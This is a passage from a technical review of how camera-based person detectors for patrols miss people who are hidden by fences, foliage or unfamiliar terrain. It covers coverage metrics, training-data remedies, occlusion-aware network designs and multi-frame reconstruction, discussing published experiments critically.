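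Distance and other continuous quantities have to be divided into ranges, and wide ranges can hide gaps. If "far" means 50 to 300 m, a person at 300 m looks a sixth as tall as one at 50 m, yet both count as the same value. Narrower ranges reduce this problem but increase the number of combinations to check.

Stefani and colleagues reduce the number of combinations by removing those that are physically impossible or can't lead to a collision, which left 76,416 in their example. They would also let a team leave out very unlikely combinations if the certifying authority agreed. Leaving those out is risky for a patrol, because people who want to stay hidden may choose exactly those combinations.

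### Counting pairs

Few teams can photograph people in all 144 combinations, and with ten factors there would be far too many. *Combinatorial coverage* counts smaller combinations instead. A *t-way combination* fixes the values of $t$ factors and ignores the rest, so "mesh, snow" is a two-way combination, or pair. If $U_t$ is the set of all possible t-way combinations and $D_t$ the set that appears in a dataset $D$, the coverage is

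$$CC_t(D) = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}.$$

The number of possible pairs in the example is the sum over every two factors:

$$\underbrace{4\cdot4}_{\text{terrain, occluder}} + \underbrace{4\cdot3 + 4\cdot3}_{\text{terrain with distance, light}} + \underbrace{4\cdot3 + 4\cdot3}_{\text{occluder with distance, light}} + \underbrace{3\cdot3}_{\text{distance, light}} = 73.$$

Every picture contains six pairs. If the car-park camera, with nothing in front of it, recorded people at all three distances by day and at dusk, its pictures would contain 17 of the 73 pairs, a coverage of 23%, however long it ran. Sixteen carefully planned pictures could cover all 73.

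Sixteen pictures are too few to train a detector. The basic measure records only whether a pair is present, but a network also learns from how often it appears. A team should therefore count a pair as covered only once it reaches a set minimum, such as 50 labeled people from several places.

Covering every pair also leaves larger combinations untested. The example has 168 three-way combinations, and the 16 pictures would contain at most 64 of them. The choice of factors matters here, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about pictures. If "mesh seen from the side" is a value of the occluder factor, then "mesh seen from the side, in snow" is a pair, which a full set of pairs must include. If the viewing angle is a separate factor, the same scene is a three-way combination and can be missing. Since the angle changes how much a fence hides, a team that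 counts only pairs should probably make the angle part of the occluder value.

### Comparing a site with the training data

An operator needs to know what is missing for a particular site. *Set difference combinatorial coverage* gives the share of the site's combinations that never appear in training. With $S$ for the training data and $T$ for the site,

$$SDCC_t(T \setminus S) = \frac{|T_t \setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}.$$

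Suppose a site has two terrains, three occluders and all the distances and light levels. These values can form 45 pairs, 40 of which occur at the site. If 10 of those 40 are absent from the training data, the set difference is 10/40, or 0.25. It would be 0 if the training data contained every pair that occurs at the site, and 1 if they contained none. A set difference of 0.25 does not mean the detector will miss a quarter of the people there.

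The result of the comparison depends on its direction, because training data from many places may contain every pair found at one small site even though the site contains few of the pairs in the training data.

A team can calculate this without pictures from the site. Somebody can list the terrain, fences and distances in an afternoon's visit and work out the light from the calendar. The training pictures take more work, because each one has to be labeled with its terrain, fences, distance and light.

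The count should include the label "person", because a thousand pictures of an empty snowfield behind mesh would cover the pair "mesh, snow" while teaching the detector that such scenes are background. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes a network meant to tell huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow instead, because its training pictures included huskies and snow but no huskies in snow.

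If "person behind mesh in snow" is missing, the team should collect:

- people behind mesh in snow, at all three distances and in all three light levels, which makes nine kinds of picture;
- the same mesh in snow with nobody behind it, so that the detector doesn't come to treat the fence itself as a sign of a person;
- people in front of the fence, to show whether later misses come from the mesh or the snow;
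- similar pictures from another snowy site, kept out of training and used only for testing.

Until it has these pictures, the operator can send a guard to that stretch of fence whenever it snows.

### Aircraft in two parts of California

*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set difference measure and illustrated it with satellite pictures from Southern and Northern California. *ATTL* (Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues) gives the details. The dataset has 32,000 pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, a quarter of which show an aircraft. A network had to classify each picture by whether it contained an aircraft, without drawing a box around the aircraft.

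The pictures came with no description except their location, so the researchers calculated 12 factors from the pixels: the average and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They split each factor into three ranges and counted only pairs of one range and one label ("aircraft" or "no aircraft"), which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

| | Southern California | Northern California |
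|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

A network trained on the southern pictures was 98% accurate on southern pictures and 92% on northern ones. A network trained on the northern pictures showed no such drop when tested on the southern ones. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, call this result surprising because the network trained on the larger, southern dataset transferred worse. The set difference, unlike the number of pictures, correctly indicated which network would transfer worse.

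All eight missing pairs involved aircraft, according to Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*. Four involved pictures with low red, green, blue or overall brightness, and the other four involved pictures where color or brightness varied strongly. A team could therefore look for dark, high-contrast pictures of aircraft.

But the missing pairs can't explain most of the errors. Fewer than 100 northern pictures contained any of them, while an accuracy of 92% on 10,849 pictures means about 850 errors. Even if the network got all of those pictures wrong, they would account for less than an eighth of its errors. The set difference indicated that the two regions differed, but most of the harm came from differences that the pairs did not capture. The experiment also compared only two regions, so the agreement could be partly luck.

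### Rotated digits and six tables of data

Further evidence comes from an earlier paper with the same title as the slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman. In it, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits turned by 15 to 90 degrees. Their factors were the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how much ink it used, and its region in a map of features that another network had learned.

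They then separated test pictures whose pairs had all appeared in training from those with at least one new pair. At 30 degrees the network was right on 76% of the first group and 51% of the second. At 45 degrees the figures were 49% and 18%. Pictures with a new pair were therefore harder for the network than others in the same test, which is stronger evidence than the California comparison.

The overall set difference was much less useful. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of the rotated digits' pairs missing from training stayed between 5% and 10%. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated digits, rose from 4% to 28%. Operators therefore have reason to rely more on the list of missing pairs than on a single figure such as 0.25.

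Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, tested the idea on six datasets of tabular measurements rather than images, covering wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale. They trained three kinds of classifier on each dataset and compared the set difference for correctly and incorrectly classified examples. The two values nearly always differed. They acknowledge that the usefulness of coverage measures depends heavily on the dataset, and their results varied a good deal across the six.

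Their remedy is *metric learning*, which transforms the data so that examples of the same class lie closer together and different classes lie farther apart. They counted two-way, three-way and four-way combinations in each dataset, which made 18 cases. The best of three metric-learning methods separated errors from correct answers more clearly in ten cases, made no significant difference in five and did worse in three, all on the rice data.

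There are two reasons to treat these results cautiously. Cody and Freeman used the reverse measure, the share of training combinations missing from a group of test examples. A good classifier makes few errors, so the group of misclassified examples is small and contains fewer combinations, and some of the difference probably reflects only group size. They also learned the transformations from all the data, including the labels of the test examples, but an operator has no such labels for a new site.

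### Driving in combinations that training left out

Current robotics research uses the same way of describing scenes. In *OT-Drive*, a study of how off-road vehicles can recognize drivable ground, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe each scene by weather, time of day and road type. They note that training data usually contain only a small part of the possible combinations. For two off-road datasets, ORFD and ORAD-3D, they made a separate test set of scenes whose combination never appeared in training.

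The table gives the mean IoU between predicted and true areas, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Network | ORFD, known | ORFD, new | ORAD-3D, known | ORAD-3D, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 85.8 |
| M2F2-Net | 91.3 | 69.0 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| ROD | 93.7 | 88.8 | 77.3 | 69.4 |
| OT-Drive | 95.4 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 89.9 |

New combinations lowered every score, but by very different amounts. OFF-Net lost 24 points on one dataset and less than three on the other. The new part of the test has only two scenes in ORFD and four in ORAD-3D, so one difficult scene could account for much of a loss.

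OT-Drive lost almost nothing. It estimates the weather $w$, time of day $d$ and road type $r$ of a picture $I$ separately and multiplies the results,

$$P(w,d,r \mid I) \approx P(w \mid I)\,P(d \mid I)\,P(r \mid I),$$

then uses the estimate to guide its reading of the ground. If training included snow by day and gravel at night, the network can reuse what it learned about each when it meets snow at night. A missing combination therefore doesn't always lead to failure, and how much it matters depends on the network.

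This probably doesn't carry over to fences. Weather and time of day change how the ground looks but leave large areas of it in view, whereas a fence hides parts of a person who may already look small in the image. OT-Drive also works from a fixed list of weather, times and road types, a limitation Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Distance between learned features

Another approach needs no list of factors. Like some of the monitors that look for unfamiliar pictures, it relies on the distance between a network's features, but it compares all the site's pictures with the training pictures in advance. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

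$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of the site's and the training features that fall in each range $x$. It is 0 if the two match. If the site's features are split evenly between two ranges and the training features are split 90 to 10, it is 0.51.

*Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) applied this measure to the California aircraft. Northern aircraft that the southern network recognized had a divergence of 0.94 from the southern aircraft, and those it missed had 1.99. For pictures without aircraft, the divergence was 2.34 when the network was right and 3.11 when it was wrong. Errors had higher divergence in both groups, but correctly classified pictures without aircraft had higher divergence than missed aircraft, so no single threshold would separate right from wrong answers. Using a different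 threshold for each group would require knowing whether the picture contains an aircraft.

Rarity is also an imperfect guide to which pictures a detector needs. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, adding the pictures with the rarest features gave worse average results than adding random ones in all four comparisons.

A distance measure shows that a picture is unusual, but a reviewer still has to work out why. If the network's features barely register a distant mesh, a picture of a person behind it will lie close to familiar pictures of open ground. Stefani and colleagues regard coverage of named conditions and of learned features as complementary, which seems right for patrols too.

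### The factor nobody named

The main objection to counting combinations is that it misses any factor nobody thought of. A dataset can contain all 73 pairs and still have no picture of a person lying down, because posture isn't one of the four factors. The measured coverage would be 100%, which could mislead an operator more than having no figure at all.

When Cody and colleagues left out the learned-feature factor in the digit experiment, coverage no longer had any relation to error. Turning a digit hardly changes its loops or its ink, so the remaining factors did not capture the rotation.

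Learned features can therefore help to find a factor that nobody has named. DataEval's *Coverage*, the guide to a tool for checking datasets, gives the example of a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. An ordinary check of the pictures' descriptions would probably find nothing wrong, but the tool looks for pictures that have too few similar ones. By default, it looks for 20 similar pictures and flags the most isolated 1% of the dataset. It will flag about 1% of even a very thorough dataset, so the result is a list for someone to inspect and can't show whether the dataset is good enough. It also can't flag cows on beaches if the dataset has none.

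A team can also check its list of factors against its pictures. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from research on automated driving: how much of the operating domain the recordings cover, and how much of the recordings the list of categories covers. A patrol team could apply the second measure simply by allowing "other" as a value. If labelers keep choosing "other" for the occluder because people are standing behind scaffolding nets, the list needs a value for those nets.

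Experiments can show which of the named factors matter. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe training a network repeatedly, each time without one combination, and testing it on pictures with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite pictures, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. The season result may be due to chance, since it was one of ten tests and had a p-value of 0.038 in the slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman. The result for viewing angle shouldn't be applied to a camera looking through a fence.

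The table of factors should also include the tricks that testers use to get past a system, since the training pictures may show none of them.

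## Which changes to training data and models reduce the misses?

When a team finds that its training pictures show nobody behind mesh in snow, the obvious remedy is to photograph people in those conditions. That can take a whole winter, so researchers have also tried simulating the missing pictures or building networks that perform better without them.

Any of these remedies can raise recall just by making the detector report more objects, real or not. This happened with Wille and colleagues' scallop detector, which found more scallops, but most of the boxes it drew were wrong. A fair comparison runs the old and new detectors on pictures of the empty site, sets both thresholds to give the same number of false alarms, and then compares recall. Most studies instead report average precision, which combines misses and false alarms in one number.

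### More places, or more pictures of one place

If people in the training pictures stand on tarmac, scree, snow and grass about equally often, and each also appears without people, the ground no longer helps to predict whether somebody is there, and the detector has to rely more on the person. Collecting pictures from more places is the best-supported remedy for new terrain. Beery and colleagues gained almost nothing from extra pictures of the same places, while in Fergus's African test the detector trained on pictures from many projects found far more animals than those trained on a regional collection. False alarms need not rise if the team also collects empty pictures in every place, because the detector can then learn the local rocks and bushes as background. More places won't help with fences unless some of the pictures show people behind them.

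*Fine-tuning* adapts a trained detector to one site by training it further on perhaps a few hundred labeled pictures from that site, usually in small steps so that it keeps most of what it learned before. False alarms should fall because the detector learns the local background. But footage from a quiet site shows almost nobody, so the detector may learn to treat everything there as background, including a person behind the fence. The team therefore needs staged pictures of colleagues at the site, some of them behind the fence. It should also set aside pictures from some days and camera positions for testing.

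Fine-tuning may do little to help networks recognize partly hidden objects if the new pictures show every object in full view, as an experiment with vehicles shows. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name vehicles in PASCAL3D+, a collection of object pictures, and tested them on cropped vehicles from COCO. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,036 COCO vehicles in full view, and separately on a larger set that added copies with artificial occluders. The table gives accuracy on the 73 test vehicles that were 60–80% hidden by real objects.

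| Training pictures | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL3D+ only | 60.3% | 71.2% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuned on vehicles in full view | 63.0% | 67.1% | 73.9% |
| Fine-tuned with artificial occluders added | 80.8% | 84.9% | 89.0% |

Fine-tuning on clear views improved accuracy on unobstructed vehicles, but it changed the number of heavily hidden vehicles identified correctly by at most three, up or down. Adding artificial occluders to the training images raised that number by another 11 to 13. The networks only had to name vehicles that were already cropped, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

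### Pasting occluders onto training pictures

Covering part of a training picture but keeping the label makes the network learn to recognize the object from what is left. The simplest version, CutOut, covers part of the picture with a gray box. *PedHunter* (2019) applies the idea to pedestrians, because more than half of those in the CityPersons street dataset are less than 20% hidden. For half of the people, it blanks one of five body parts, never the head. This hides only about a tenth of the people's total area, to keep the detector from paying too much attention to the blanks.

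Covering parts of training pictures with blank boxes imitates a wall better than a fence. *FenceMask* (2020) argues that a randomly placed block can cover most of an object and mislead the network, and it uses a sparse, regular pattern instead. Its general detection test used the COCO dataset, and a good score there is weak evidence that a model will detect people behind a real fence.

Covering parts of training images helps detectors find partly hidden objects, and covering them with real objects works better than using blank patches. In a detection test by Kortylewski and colleagues, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 24.6 for vehicles that were 60–80% hidden. Training with CutOut, which blanks out patches of the image, raised it to 33.3, while training with pictures of real objects pasted into the images raised it to 45.6. Average precision for fully visible vehicles also rose, from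 77.2 to 82.5.

The artificial trees used by Pegoraro and Pflugfelder are the closest match to conditions at a forest border, and they helped with slightly and moderately hidden people. The researchers attribute the remaining failures partly to trees that did not imitate fragmented occlusion accurately enough. They also trained only on pictures that contained people, so the detector could have learned to treat branches as a sign of a person. A team that pastes fences into training pictures should therefore also paste them into scenes without people.

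The training data should also limit how much of a person the fence hides. If almost no pixels show the person separately from the wire, labeling the patch "person" mostly trains the detector to classify wire as a person.

### Synthetic scenes and unlabeled pictures

A simulator can generate and automatically label whole training scenes, with people in any posture behind any fence. Unlike pasting, it can also show the shadows the bars cast on a person and the view along the fence. The detector may learn to recognize rendered people rather than real ones, so a team would normally train on a mix of rendered scenes and photographs, then test the detector on photographs alone.

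Generated pictures helped Ilyas and colleagues find far more unfamiliar obstacles on roads, but also led to many false detections. The obstacles were in plain view, so the result doesn't apply to people behind fences.

*Adaptation without labels* uses pictures from the new site that nobody has marked. In a common version, called self-training, the detector's confident boxes serve as labels for another round of training. If 100 people appear in the pictures and the detector finds 60, those 60 become examples of people in the new terrain, which may help. But unless the method leaves out doubtful areas, the other 40 become examples of background, and the detector becomes more confident that people like them are background. If it confidently marks a boulder as a person, the new round also trains it to repeat that mistake.

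Another version of adaptation without labels only recalculates the averages that the network uses to scale its features. This can correct for a darker or hazier site, but it can't restore what a fence hides. In the Japanese camera-trap comparison, training methods meant to close gaps between regions didn't fully close them. Adaptation without labels therefore seems a poor choice for an operator whose main worry is people the detector already misses.

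### Choosing which pictures to label

Labeling is expensive, so a team with thousands of new pictures has to choose which to label first. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, rank candidates by the combinations they would add to the training data. If a candidate contains $m_t$ combinations of $t$ values that the labeled data lack, its *coverage density* is

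$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{6} \frac{m_t}{t}.$$

A picture described as "snow, mesh, far, dusk" might have only one missing pair, "snow, mesh". The two three-way combinations that contain this pair must also be missing, and so must the four-way combination. If nothing else is missing, the density is 1/2 + 2/3 + 1/4, or about 1.4. The density is 0.25 if only the four-way combination is missing.

The researchers tested the ranking on six tables of data without images, on subjects such as chess positions and car ratings. They used one kind of classifier to pick examples in batches, then trained it and two other kinds on those examples, which gave 18 comparisons. Picking by coverage density alone did worse than picking at random in 13 of them. Multiplying the density by the classifier's uncertainty beat random picking in 14, but by at most about 6.5%. Uncertainty alone beat random picking in only eight.

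Coverage alone probably picks too many oddities. The better, combined method has a weakness of its own on patrol, because it measures uncertainty as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y).$$

With two classes, a score of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, but a person behind mesh whom the detector scores at 0.04 has an entropy of only 0.17. The combined ranking would move that picture down the list because the detector is confident in its wrong answer. A team looking for misses should reserve part of its labeling budget for combinations of terrain, fence and light that are missing from the training data, whatever the detector's confidence. Maps and timestamps can supply those three labels, but somebody still has to check whether a person is there.

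### A network with a separate explanation for occluders

An ordinary network treats wire in front of a person's chest as evidence about the person. A *compositional network*, the design that Kortylewski and colleagues proposed, can treat it as something in the way. It first learns a dictionary of typical features, many of which correspond to object parts such as wheels. For each class and viewpoint, it also learns a template of where each part should appear. In every cell $i$ of the feature grid, two explanations then compete for the feature $f_i$:

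$$E_i = (1-\pi)\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,p(f_i \mid k), \qquad O_i = \pi \max_n \sum_k \beta_{n,k}\,p(f_i \mid k).$$

$E_i$ is the object's explanation. The weight $\alpha_{i,k}$ is how strongly the template expects part $k$ in that cell. $O_i$ is the occluder's explanation, and its weights $\beta_{n,k}$ are the same in every cell, because an occluder can be anywhere. The network learns five occluder models from ordinary scenes that don't contain the objects it looks for. The fixed number $\pi$ is the assumed chance that a cell is hidden. The total score takes the better explanation in each cell:

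$$s = \sum_i \max(\log E_i,\ \log O_i).$$

Suppose an object covers four cells, two of them hidden. The "person" template scores −1 in each visible cell and −9 in each hidden one, a total of −20. The "dog" template scores −4, −4, −5 and −5, a total of −18, so a network without an occluder model classifies the object as a dog. If an occluder model scores −4 in every cell, that score replaces any lower one. This limits how much the hidden cells can reduce each total, so "person" now scores −10 and "dog" −16, and the network classifies the object as a person.

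For detection, a further weight $\omega$ sets how much of $E_i$ comes from the object's surroundings. Kortylewski and colleagues trained on PASCAL3D+ and tested on COCO, with these average precisions:

| Detector | In full view | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with pasted objects | 82.5 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
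| Compositional, $\omega$ = 0.5 | 81.6 | 70.8 | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| Compositional, $\omega$ = 0.2 | 86.8 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| Compositional, $\omega$ = 0 | 89.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 54.4 |

The compositional rows are for the version built on VGG-16. With $\omega$, the weight given to the surroundings, at 0.5, it did worse on the most hidden vehicles than Faster R-CNN trained with pasted objects. Reducing $\omega$ to 0.2 added 19 points, so much of the gain came from relying less on the surroundings. The researchers argue that this also prevents false alarms, because finding strongly hidden objects requires a lower threshold, at which the model can mistake blue sky alone for evidence of an airplane.

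The design performs worse than Faster R-CNN on familiar, easy pictures. On unobstructed PASCAL3D+ vehicles, it scored 92.6, compared with 98.0 for Faster R-CNN. Ignoring the surroundings could also make distant people harder to detect, since Pezzementi and colleagues found context useful for detecting them.

### Why it came last in a later benchmark

Kassaw and colleagues included a compositional network in their benchmark because it had beaten other designs made for occlusion. They noted that earlier tests had compared such designs mainly with old networks and on few classes. The compositional network came last in their comparison. They did not isolate the cause, but the original experiments suggest several possible causes.

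A template of part positions suits a bus better than an animal that bends, and most of the classes in the later benchmark were animals. The original design has only four templates per class, one for each typical viewpoint. Kortylewski and colleagues suggested that the design needed work on animals. A person who crouches or crawls probably poses a similar problem.

The advantage had also begun to shrink in the original tests as the number of classes grew. With 25 ImageNet classes, the compositional version of ResNeXt correctly identified 31% of heavily hidden objects, compared with 21% for ResNeXt trained with CutOut. With 100 classes, the figures were 15–16% and 10.5%, and the compositional version was about three points worse, or slightly more, on fully visible objects, depending on the size of its dictionary.

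Misalignment may have contributed too, because the template has to be centered on the whole object, including its hidden parts. The design's COCO score on vehicles in full view dropped to 60.0 when its own search for the object's center and corners was replaced with boxes from Faster R-CNN's proposal network, which mostly cover only the visible part. The later benchmark cropped objects by their labeled boxes, so many objects would have been off-center if those boxes followed the visible parts.

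A fine mesh fence causes a more basic problem because it puts wire and person in every cell, while the occluder model works when some cells are hidden and others are clear. In the example above, "person" might then score −6 everywhere, so the occluder explanation, at −4, would score higher in all four cells. "Dog" would get the same total, so the network would correctly detect that something is in the way but could not identify what is behind it.

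### Why transformers tolerate missing patches

A convolutional filter combines neighboring parts of the picture with weights that training has fixed. If an occluder covers half of the filter's area, half of its input comes from the occluder, and the boundary adds a strong edge. A transformer calculates its weights anew for every picture. A patch receives information from patch $j$ in proportion to

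$$a_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_l e^{u_l}},$$

where $u_j$ measures how relevant patch $j$ looks. Take two visible patches with $u = 3$ and two covered ones with $u = 0$. The covered half of the area then supplies only 5% of the information, and distant visible parts can contribute directly. If bars run through all four patches, they may all look equally relevant, and the transformer has nothing clean to choose. That fits the small-squares experiment by Kassaw and colleagues, in which Swin lost its near-human accuracy.

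Training also explains part of the transformers' lead. Developers commonly train modern transformers with Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. Both make the network learn from incomplete objects. If an operator retrains a transformer without them, the model may lose some of its tolerance for such objects.

### Large pretrained models

Models pretrained on huge, general image collections can supply features that a small team could not get from its own pictures. *WildOS* (Shah, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, RADIO, on a four-legged robot that searches outdoors for whatever an operator types, such as "orange flag". The researchers left RADIO unchanged and trained only small additions to it. One addition marks openings worth exploring, such as the end of a trail, and was trained on 350 hand-labeled pictures. Another marks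 safe ground and was trained on a separate set of 7,436 pictures.

The robot worked in off-road and urban areas without retraining. To reach a goal behind a circular fence, it travelled an average of 116.7 m, compared with 126.6 m for a version that did not use camera data from beyond about 10 m. Each average covers only three runs.

This evidence concerns navigation and doesn't measure recall for hidden objects. The fence in the test was an obstacle to walk around, with nobody behind it to find. The robot also reached a large NASA sign and searched for a flag, a garbage container and a golf cart, but Shah and colleagues don't report how often it overlooked something. If the robot misses its target because of distance or occlusion, it continues toward the rough position the operator gave it.

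The robot accepts an object when its features match the typed words closely enough. It uses one threshold for everything, although the best threshold differed between kinds of object, so anyone using such a system on patrol would have to set the threshold for "person" and count the false alarms. The model also processed its three cameras only 1.4 times a second, which would give it five or six chances to detect a person visible through a fence for four seconds.

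Broad pretraining has had mixed results elsewhere. General pretrained features may have helped RF-DETR on the American mines, but broad training did little for YOLO-Worldv2 there, and Grounding DINO still reported a hidden soup can despite its broad training. Broad pretraining probably helps more with unfamiliar terrain than with missing pixels.

### Training on what people find difficult

People searching drone pictures also miss a person more often when that person is distant or hidden, and *Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) used this pattern to train a detector. The pictures came from NOMAD, a search-and-rescue dataset in which 100 actors appear at five distances from 10 to 90 m and ten levels of visibility. Online participants searched 4,883 of these pictures for the person by moving an on-screen magnifying glass over them. An answer counted as correct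 if the glass touched any part of the box marking the person. Every set of 13 pictures included three easy ones to identify careless participants.

Accuracy fell with distance and occlusion. Each combination of distance and visibility had about 100 pictures, enough for a rough estimate. The participants knew that every picture contained a person, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people raise false alarms.

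The researchers turned human accuracy $a$, in percent, into a tolerance $\sigma = 100 - a$. If the center of a predicted box is a distance $d$ from the true center, the penalty is

$$h = 1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

and training minimizes $0.05h + 0.95(1-h)L$, where $L$ is the usual loss for a badly placed box. The idea is to be strict about position where people do well and lenient where they struggle, and to get the center right before the edges.

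The formula may not work quite as intended. Suppose a box is 10 pixels off and $L$ is 1. The total loss is 0.60 for a picture where people are 90% accurate ($h$ = 0.39) and 0.94 for one where they are 40% accurate ($h$ = 0.01). With these weights, the same error produces a larger loss in the harder picture, so some of the gain may come from emphasizing hard pictures.

In a comparison with five training runs of each version, a RetinaNet detector trained this way beat the ordinary one mainly at 70 m, across several levels of visibility. It did no worse at short range and improved little at 90 m. The method adds no computation once the detector is in use. Russell Bernal and colleagues call performance too poor whenever less than half of the person was visible from farther than 10 m.

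The modest gain is unsurprising because the method changes only how the detector learns to place boxes, and Miller and colleagues found that RetinaNet's misses come mostly from its classifier. A penalty based on human accuracy might help more if it were applied to classification.

### Which remedies have been tested in new places?

| Remedy | What was new in the test |
|---|---|
| Training pictures from many places | Places, for wildlife |
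| Fine-tuning on clear views | Pictures from the same collection as the fine-tuning set |
| Artificial trees (Pegoraro and Pflugfelder) | Real people in a forest, but the tree trunks came from the test videos |
| Pasted objects and compositional detectors (Kortylewski and colleagues) | A different picture collection, for vehicles |
| Choosing data by coverage (Katragadda and colleagues) | Mostly random parts of the same tables |
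| Training on human difficulty (Russell Bernal and colleagues) | Actors, with no separate test on new places |
| Large pretrained model (Shah and colleagues) | Terrain, for navigation only |

None of these tests included people behind a fence at a site absent from the training images. For an operator who has to choose now, the best option is probably to train on images from varied places and paste in fences, including some with nobody behind them. Both methods can be applied to an existing detector, and a few staged walks at a new site would show whether they helped.

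## Can motion, more viewpoints or other sensors recover the object?

A second picture can sometimes show parts of a person that a fence hid in the first. Training can't supply those parts, though it can teach a detector to make better use of the visible ones. When a camera moves sideways, nearby things shift across its picture more than distant ones, an effect called *parallax*. The bars of a fence therefore slide across the person behind it, and different parts of the person appear in the gaps. Different parts also appear if the camera stays still and the person walks.

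Suppose a camera is at distance $d_f$ from the fence and $d_p$ from the person, and moves sideways by $b$. The strips that the bars hide then move across the person by

$$s = b\,\frac{d_p - d_f}{d_f}.$$

For example, a robot might drive along a fence with its camera pointing sideways, 2 m from the bars, while a person stands 3 m behind the fence. If the bars are 1 cm wide and 5 cm apart, each one hides a strip of the person 2.5 cm wide. The strips move 1.5 times as far as the robot does, so everything that was hidden is uncovered after the robot drives 1.7 cm. At 1 m per second and 30 frames per second, two successive frames together show the whole person.

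It doesn't always work this well. Driving sideways never uncovers what the horizontal wires of a mesh hide. If the person stands only 10 cm behind the fence, the robot has to move 21 cm instead of 1.7 cm. And if neither the camera nor the person moves, the fence hides the same strips in every frame.

### How much shows up over time?

Foliage has irregular gaps, so the calculation has to use probabilities. If leaves hide a point on the person with probability 0.9 in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance that the point stays hidden through 25 frames is

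$$0.9^{25} \approx 0.07.$$

About 93% of the person would then be visible at least once.

Pflugfelder and colleagues measured this share in their videos of the cartoon ape behind triangles. At about 90% occlusion, with an average of 26 frames, 84% of the ape was visible at least once. The other 16% stayed hidden, about twice as much as the calculation predicts.

Part of the shortfall comes from averaging over videos of different lengths. If half of them had 14 frames and half had 38, an average of 12% would stay hidden even if the frames were independent, because shortening a video raises the hidden share more than lengthening it by the same amount lowers it.

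The rest probably comes from frames that are not independent. In one video with 92.3% occlusion, the ape moved about 3 pixels per frame, and 25 frames revealed 71% of it, about as much as 16 independent frames would. If all 25 had been independent, they would have revealed 86%. In another video, with 70% occlusion and movement of about 7 pixels per frame, 13 frames revealed 99%, as independence predicts.

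*A Statistical View on Synthetic Aperture Imaging for Occlusion Removal* (Kurmi, Schedl and Bimber, 2019) explains why the size of the shift matters. If a leaf is 5 pixels wide and shifts by 3 between views, it still covers two fifths of the points it covered before. Two views are independent only if the shift is at least as large as the leaf, and a larger shift brings no further gain. In the ape videos, the higher occlusion levels came from larger triangles, so the same movement uncovered less.

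### Finding the motion that makes the object sharp

Seeing most of an object over 25 frames helps only if software can put the pieces together, and for that it has to know how the object moved. The method that Pflugfelder and colleagues propose finds the motion by trial:

1. Choose a trial motion, such as 6 pixels to the right per frame.
2. Shift every frame back by that motion, so that an object moving this way would stay in one place.
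3. Average the shifted frames.
4. Measure the contrast of the average inside a window, then repeat with other motions and keep the one with the highest contrast.

For a trial motion of $\alpha$ pixels across and $\beta$ pixels down per frame, the average of $T$ frames is

$$\hat I(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t\big(u+(t-r)\alpha,\; v+(t-r)\beta\big),$$

where $I_t(u,v)$ is the brightness of frame $t$ at a given pixel and $r$ is the frame in which the object should appear. With the right motion, the pieces of the object fall on top of one another and the leaves smear into a haze. With a wrong one, everything that moves differently is blurred, so the contrast is lower. The measure of contrast is the variance of the brightness.

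The window covers 10% of the image and sits where successive frames differ most. Without it, bright sky and dark trunks elsewhere could outweigh the object. The search must also skip motions close to zero, because with a fixed camera the leaves and the background are sharpest when the frames aren't shifted.

The object looks faint in the averaged image. If leaves hide a point in 90% of the images, only a tenth of its averaged brightness comes from the object, so two patches of clothing that differ by 50 gray levels differ by about 5 in the average. Stretching the contrast restores the difference but also amplifies any remaining traces of leaves.

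These averaged images raised CLIP's accuracy on the ape from 2% to 70% at about 90% occlusion. At lower occlusion levels, CLIP made no mistakes on them. But all 300 videos in the classification test showed the same cartoon ape, so the false alarm rate on videos without an object is unknown. Pflugfelder and colleagues also reconstructed five other cartoon figures, but they didn't test whether CLIP could name them.

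### Three walkers and a car

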